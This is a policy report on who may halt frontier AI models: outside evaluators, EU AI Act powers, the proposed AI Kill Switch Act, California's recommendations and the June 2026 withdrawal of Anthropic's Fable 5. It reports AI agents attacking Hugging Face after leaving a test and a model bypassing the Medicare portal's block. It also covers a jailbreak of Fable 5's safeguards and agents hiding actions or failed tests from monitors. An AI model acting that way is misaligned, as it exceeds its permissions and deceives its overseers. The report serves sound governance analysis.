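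In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company and the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The case for embedded evaluators is that many dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

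Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

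OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its own access falls short. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Such a record lets outsiders see where a developer withheld something, even if they cannot learn what it was.

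### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An evaluator that depends on the developer may hesitate to report bad news. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it could lose other business by displeasing Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

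Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI still has influence, because it chose the four organizations and must approve Transluce's staff. It will also select the employees Apollo Research can speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer can have sound security reasons for screening visitors, but it could also use that power to keep out its most persistent critics. If all developers paid a levy to a public body that assigned the checkers, they would fund the checks without choosing who carries them out.

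The parties have argued most over publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, cites two people who said that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, does not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

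METR's first results from Anthropic show how much redaction can matter. This work began before the September pledge and is separate from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others speed up their own AI development.

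An outside checker with access to a developer's private evidence can still disagree with the developer about what it shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had triggered a halt, Anthropic and METR might have disagreed about whether one was due, despite having read much of the same private evidence. Lawmakers would need to specify whose judgment prevails in such a dispute.

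None of these agreements is known to let an evaluator stop a model. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators can currently warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose that companies first publish who within the company can halt a system. A contract could later give an outside supervisor that authority, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. They also ask for evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system, because it may otherwise fail when needed.

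### Approvals that need two parties

The law could require the agreement of both the developer and a checker, instead of giving the checker sole authority. The effect depends on which decision needs their agreement. Suppose the checker recognizes a mild warning nine times in ten, and a more serious one equally often. If the model may keep running only when both agree, it halts on average after 8 of the mild warnings, 13.5 of the middling ones and all 5 of the most serious. The average loss is 4.01 per warning.

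Suppose that a halt requires both the developer and the checker to agree. The developer refuses after every middling warning, and the checker mistakenly refuses after one in ten of the most serious. The average loss is 7.97, which is worse than the 7.42 when the developer decides alone. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) described how requiring more approvals lets through fewer bad projects but blocks more good ones. For a deployed model, approval should be required for continued use. The law must also specify what happens while the checker is still deciding, or the developer could gain by prolonging the discussion.

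### Boards that monitor clinical trials

Drug trials have long used independent checkers called data monitoring committees. Each is a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine a trial's results while it is still running. They can see which patients received the drug, while the sponsoring company and the treating doctors usually cannot. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

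In December 2006 the committee overseeing a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial at once. The sponsor usually appoints and pays such a committee, so a checker can be useful even when the company pays it. But the sponsor cannot filter results it has not seen, and the committee normally uses stopping guidelines the parties agreed on before anyone knew the results. A sponsor that ignored the committee's advice would also have to answer to regulators and ethics committees.

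A developer cannot be blind to its own model's behavior in this way. But the law could require monitoring tools to send alerts to a checker and the company's engineers at the same time, which would prevent delay and selective reporting. The alerts would still be harder to interpret than trial results, because a trial has a comparison group and a count of deaths, while an alert about an AI agent may have an innocent explanation and no obvious baseline.

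### Permission that lapses

Under most of these arrangements, a model keeps running until somebody finds a reason to stop it. The law could instead grant permission for a fixed period, which lapses unless the developer shows that the model is still safe enough. The European Union does something similar with medicines that meet an urgent need, approving them conditionally before the evidence is complete. These approvals last one year, and the company must apply to renew them.

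A developer that stays silent keeps its model running under a reporting duty but loses the model under a lapse. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, those with good products disclose it and buyers assume the worst about the rest. Similarly, a developer with convincing evidence of safety would disclose it without being threatened with a penalty of 42.

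The drawback is more false halts, because a developer may be unable to prove that a harmless model is harmless. Suppose the developer must make this showing after each of the 100 warnings, and succeeds after a share r of the mild warnings but never after the more serious ones. The total loss is then 932 − 640r. If r is 1, the loss is 292, which is the ideal. If r is 0, the model always halts, as it does under the uninformed regulator. The rule beats developer control only if r is above about 30 percent, and even that might be difficult to reach for a model that can recognize tests. A gradual lapse that removed the riskiest capabilities first would reduce the loss from a failed showing.

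Another difficulty is that a developer whose model fails can change something and try again. If a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, it has a 46 percent chance of passing at least once in 12 independent attempts. deVadoss examines a rule that halves the permitted error at every attempt. This caps the total risk of wrongly approving a system, but after enough attempts even an acceptable system has little chance of passing. deVadoss also considers a rule that limits the expected share of approvals that go to unacceptable systems and lets acceptable systems keep passing.

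When judging whether lapses were working, regulators would also need to count the cost of whatever people use instead of the model. deVadoss points out that a measure based only on a system's failures leaves out this cost and so always favors withdrawing the system. Suppose a model fails in 5 percent of its tasks, the people who replace it fail in 2 percent, and each failure does $1,000 of harm. Withdrawal then prevents an average of $30 of harm per task, so it is worthwhile only if the replacement adds less than $30 to the cost of each task.

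## Halt powers in existing and proposed law

Few laws give anyone the authority to halt a deployed model. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding stopping requirement. He counts three kinds of requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a rule that it must be possible to halt the system.

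The EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and one of two South Korean framework acts provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other Korean act, California's AI Transparency Act and two sets of Chinese rules on AI services provide only for stopping a service or somebody's use of it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to danger. California's act, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's labeling of AI-generated content.

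The other 33 instruments either do not address halting or do so without legal force. They include the safety frameworks in which developers commit to delaying or withholding a dangerous model. A company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The count of seven depends partly on what Perez chose to include. He counted orders to end a violation if complying might mean withdrawing the system, but left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as a Texas law that requires the state to suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle that is not in safe condition. Counting such laws would raise the total but would not add a power to halt a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. Perez found only one binding provision that applies to those models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act.

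The United States has no federal equivalent. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, recognizes the risks of frontier models but does not specify who may halt one. The government relied on export-control law when it acted against Anthropic's models that month.

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A proposed amendment concerns shutting down AI workloads, the computing jobs that data centers run for AI systems. A power to shut down workloads could stop a model even if its developer was abroad or refused to cooperate. But a data center's operator may not know which customer's job is dangerous, and the developer may be able to move the job elsewhere.

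### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

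A qualified alert resembles the triggers in the economic theory in that a court can easily verify that the panel sent one, but it only opens an investigation and gives no one the authority to halt a model. The Commission already has that authority, and the AI Office can evaluate a model without an alert.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is a more severe measure, yet the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect solid evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission does not have to wait for an incident, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm as well as actual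 harm.

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Developers also have a right to be heard and normally get at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards.

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so the fine is its main way to make a developer comply.

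The Act is written for models that companies place on the market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI. In a similar European case, the developer could argue that the Commission had no authority over the model, and the Commission would have to show that the exclusion did not apply.

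### Stop duties for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or safety components of regulated products. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, a business using the system must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 20 requires a provider that learns its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

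These duties give the first decision to the business closest to the system's use. A hospital may notice strange recommendations before the developer does, and it can stop using the system without proving that the system is dangerous. But it can stop only its own use, and other customers may keep using the system until the provider or an authority acts.

Perez points out that no public authority can invoke the operational stops in Articles 14 and 26. National authorities can, however, order the withdrawal or recall of a high-risk system that presents a risk, and the Act defines a recall to include disabling the system's use.

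Most of this does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would authorize the secretary of Homeland Security to order a halt. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to U.S. Congress records. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse.

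Lieu's office published a draft of the bill dated July 13. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill as introduced matches that draft on the companies covered, the reporting deadline, the exclusion for testing and the penalties.

The draft covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company with a powerful model and little revenue would be exempt at first, although the secretary could change the definitions by rule.

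Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system's inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. The developer would keep the switch, and the secretary could order the developer to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

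- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

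None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

The secretary would have to consult the secretary of Commerce and the director of National Intelligence before ordering a halt, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The developer would carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where possible. Officials would then check that the developer had complied, by audit or inspection if necessary.

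A developer that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but its petition would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the developer could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The draft contains no rule on how or when a halt ends, so unless a court struck the order down, the developer would depend on the secretary to lift it.

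Developers would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by August 12. If the incident had qualified, the report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. Fifteen days is still slow for an emergency power, because the secretary may not know there is anything to halt until the report arrives.

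Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, the higher figure is about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could keep the model running, pay the maximum fine and still keep most of that revenue. The fine would also come only after notice and a hearing. A lawsuit by the attorney general is the stronger threat to a large developer, because a court could order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refused.

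One clause could weaken the duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism. Under it, a "technical defect that results in a violation" does not count as a violation if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovery. If a software fault disabled the mechanism during an emergency, the developer could argue that it owed no penalty as long as it fixed the fault within that period.

### Would the events of 2026 have counted?

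Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the June dispute over Anthropic's models. The draft's wording probably covers neither.

The Hugging Face attack began during a test of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that the draft's exclusion for structured testing covers everything the agents did. The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment when they attacked another company. The reply is reasonable, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. A court would have to decide whether actions still count as part of a test after the system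 has left the test environment.

Broadband Breakfast raises a second difficulty, which is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The draft supports both this reading and a broader one. A company qualifies by selling at least one powerful system, but whether a system is covered depends only on how much computing power went into developing it. OpenAI could therefore qualify because of its public models, and its unreleased model could also be covered.

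Even if the attack happened outside testing, it may not have been a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI presumably intended the agents to succeed at the test without attacking a real company. Depending on how broadly one describes the goal, the agents were pursuing either an unintended goal or an intended goal by unintended means.

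The Medicare break-in raises the same question without the complication of testing. The model bypassed the portal's block to find the figures OpenAI had asked for, so it was pursuing the goal it had been given. The block was also the Australian agency's, while the draft seems to deal mainly with restrictions set by the developer or operator.

The draft fits the June dispute worst. The government objected that someone had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Bypassing a safeguard does not in itself make the model disobey a shutdown instruction, hide from a monitor or pursue a goal of its own, and Anthropic maintained that no harm had been shown. On a natural reading of the draft, no covered incident had occurred, so the secretary could not have ordered a halt.

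The draft's emergency clause allows an order to halt a model only once an incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one is not enough, although Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill in the sponsors' press release for letting the government act on a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The secretary's rules on shutdown capability may include graduated measures for use where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but the power to order a halt is separate from those rules.

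### What an outsider could prove

Some covered incidents are easier to verify than others. Records can show that a system kept running after an operator sent a shutdown instruction. Deaths and financial losses are also verifiable, but only after most of the harm has happened, and people may still dispute what caused them.

The provisions that could give an earlier warning rely on facts that outsiders would struggle to establish. The developer is the main witness to what it intended, so if it wants to avoid a halt, it can say that odd behavior was part of the design. This defense would be risky after a break-in, because admitting intent could expose the company to prosecution, but much safer for ambiguous behavior, such as an agent copying more files than its task required.

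Concealment is even harder to prove. If a model hides its actions successfully, the monitor has nothing to report, so in practice the provision applies only to failed attempts. Even with evidence, someone must distinguish hiding from an ordinary mistake. An agent might leave a step out of its log because it was evading the monitor or because its developers never programmed it to record that step. The draft also mentions concealed "intention", although even the developer may be unable to tell what a model intended.

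The incidents these provisions cover are broadly defined as well as hard to prove. Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. If a coding agent hides a failed test from a monitoring tool to make its work look better, that meets the definition of a covered incident even if nobody is harmed. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which probably rules out a shutdown, but the secretary would have the authority to intervene.

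The draft sets no standard of proof for the secretary's determination. Under ordinary US administrative law, a court would ask whether the secretary had considered the relevant evidence and reached a reasoned conclusion, and would usually defer on technical judgments. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts have interpreted unclear statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency. A court might therefore accept the secretary's finding that an agent had concealed something but reject the finding that it had done so outside "structured testing".

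If the courts read the terms broadly, the arrangement comes close to regulator control, because powerful models will often do something that qualifies. In the example of the 100 warnings, a regulator that can always intervene but knows little has the worse average loss of the two parties, 9.32. If the courts read the terms narrowly, the secretary will rarely have authority before serious harm occurs, and the developer will in effect decide what to do about most warnings.

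### Supporters and critics

The strongest argument for the bill is that it would require developers to be able to halt their models. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their models down. This duty would be useful even if the secretary never issued an order, because developers could also use the ability when they decided to halt a model themselves. The argument fits Perez's finding that, among autonomous systems, the technical means to stop was usually what was missing.

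Supporters also want a settled procedure. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Under a dedicated statute, the developer would at least know who can issue an order and how to contest it. The sponsors cite polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show support for giving a particular official the right to order a shutdown.

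Thierer thinks the power is more likely to be misused than to stop a cyberattack in time. The draft partly supports both concerns. The list of incidents is broad, the secretary rules on objections to the secretary's own orders, and no clause limits how long a halt can last. The Hugging Face attack was over within days, well inside the 15-day reporting period. Thierer also thinks any government off switch for an information technology would endanger free speech. Reason notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears.

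His other objections are weaker against this bill. He warns that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety, but they would still need to keep customers and avoid lawsuits. He also compares the bill to the years of approvals that, in his view, held back American commercial drones, but the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model. Its main routine burdens are keeping a working switch and reporting incidents.

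Thierer is right that American law does not generally govern Chinese systems. But the draft could cover a foreign developer that earned enough from a hosted service, because it is not limited to American companies. Enforcing an order against a company with no staff or assets in the United States would be much harder, and an order could not halt the use of openly released weights.

### California's proposal

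California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents but gives state officials no power to halt a model. A California State Assembly analysis written before the law passed gives the reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so many break-ins by AI agents would not qualify. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to build a kill switch.

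In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, including on a kill switch. The agencies published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 16. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the outside experts who advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracts and AI alignment.

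The report recommends that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown if they have credible reason to fear an imminent catastrophe and the company cannot or will not act. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force pending court review. A company could contest other corrective orders before complying. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu story, adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

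UA.News describes the required evidence more strictly, as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. In the example of the 100 warnings, officials might find "compelling evidence" only after the 5 most serious warnings, where the chance of danger is 60 percent. A developer with ordinary incentives halts after those anyway, so the power would add nothing. If competition had made the developer unwilling to halt at all, the power would reduce the average loss from 12.92 to 7.42. "Credible reason" could also cover the 15 middling warnings, where the chance of danger is 20 percent and which account for most of the avoidable loss.

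California's proposal is closer to contingent control than H.R. 9917 is. The developer has the first chance to act, and the state gains halt authority only if there is a grave danger and the developer fails to deal with it. Officials could act before an incident occurs. But "imminent" and "catastrophe" are no easier to verify than "unintended", and a developer will often say that it is already containing the problem, which would leave officials to judge whether its measures were good enough.

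The report's other recommendations would give officials more information to judge by. Licensed verification organizations would test models throughout their development and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would consider assigning auditors itself so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require developers to show that they can shut their models down.

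It would shorten the reporting deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's report on the Medicare break-in would have been due by August 14.

None of this is law. The legislature would have to pass it, and members could introduce bills from December 7. Congress might also limit what the state can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that a rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was introduced with a provision barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could leave California with a shutdown power but less of the evidence needed to use it well. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since outlined a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lieu's draft has no clause overriding state laws on shutdowns.

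### Whether the halt stands during review

A developer that challenges a halt will usually want to resume running its model while the court considers the case. Under H.R. 9917, petitioning the secretary does not suspend the order, and the draft does not mention a court suspending it. Under the ordinary rules, the developer could ask the appeals court for a stay. The court would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how a stay would affect others, and whether a stay would serve the public interest.

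A developer has about two months to challenge a binding European Commission decision in the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it, which it can do in urgent cases. California's proposal would let a company ask for a temporary injunction against a shutdown.

When a court decides whether to suspend a halt during review, it is deciding whether to let a possibly dangerous model run, with less information than it will have at the end. In the example of the 100 warnings, society should keep a model halted if the chance of danger is above 5 percent. Suppose the regulator can halt only when the trigger from the earlier example fires. The developer agrees with halting after the most serious warnings, so it contests only the other halts, which average 8 after mild warnings and 10.5 after middling ones. The chance of danger in these contested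 cases averages about 12 percent, so the halt should stand during review.

If the regulator halts the model after every warning, the developer contests 95 halts, and the chance of danger in those cases averages only 4 percent. A court that knew nothing more about each case should then suspend the halt. A law that keeps halt orders in force during review is therefore easier to defend if it also limits when officials can issue them.

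The length of the review also matters, because the loss from a false halt grows as customers leave, while a dangerous model might do most of its harm early. If a long review raised the loss from a false halt from 10 to more than about 25, and the harm from a missed halt stayed at 190, suspension would become the better choice even in the first case. H.R. 9917 gives the secretary five days to reply but sets no deadline for the court.

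The table compares the main powers as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Who can halt | Trigger | Evidence required | During review | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93; enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission, through a request backed by fines | Restriction, withdrawal or recall is "necessary and appropriate" | No set standard for withdrawal; "serious and substantiated concern" for measures to reduce systemic risk | Stands unless a court suspends it | No stated condition |
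| EU AI Act, Article 26, for high-risk systems; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The business using the system, for its own use only | Its use may present a risk | "Reason to consider" that it does | No order to review | No stated condition |
| H.R. 9917; in a House committee on November 26 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing | The secretary's determination, with no standard of proof | Stands despite a petition to the secretary; a court could suspend it | No stated condition |
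| California's recommendations; not law | State officials, if the company cannot or will not act | Imminent catastrophe | Credible reason to fear it | Stands pending court review, unless a court blocks it | Officials lift it once the imminent danger has passed |

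## What happened when models were halted

When the US government halted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, and used none of these powers. Access returned within three weeks, but officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the models were, and the government kept most of its evidence private.

### Release and withdrawal

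Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards to block requests for help with hacking. Those safeguards mattered because, by Anthropic's account, the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

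Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to bypasses.

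Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

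On June 12, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report.

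Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, not only the people the order covered. The models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The halt was easy to carry out because they ran on a service that Anthropic controlled.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The article quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models", which partly supports this claim.

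### Two accounts of the same warning

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP reports that a senior White House official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

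Officials had some reason to worry even if the Amazon finding was minor. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and a technique that got past them in one place suggested that other techniques might get further. Officials also trusted Anthropic less by then. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

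In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if every developer had to meet the standard applied to Fable 5.

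The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a real chance to respond. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Both accounts of the calls may be honest. If Amodei spent them arguing that the bypass was too minor to justify a withdrawal, officials could fairly have called that a refusal. But Anthropic could hardly have produced a tested fix in 90 minutes. The filter it eventually used took more than two weeks to develop. According to press accounts, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider currently impossible.

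The dispute also followed months of conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by naming the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic was challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials had published little to support their judgment, and his reaction made it harder to trust, though it doesn't show that they invented the danger.

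### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, allowing a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

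The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the one with more. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. The government could examine a short list of companies but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic offered Fable 5, so for them officials had to rely on the safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 30, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, about 18 days after the halt began.

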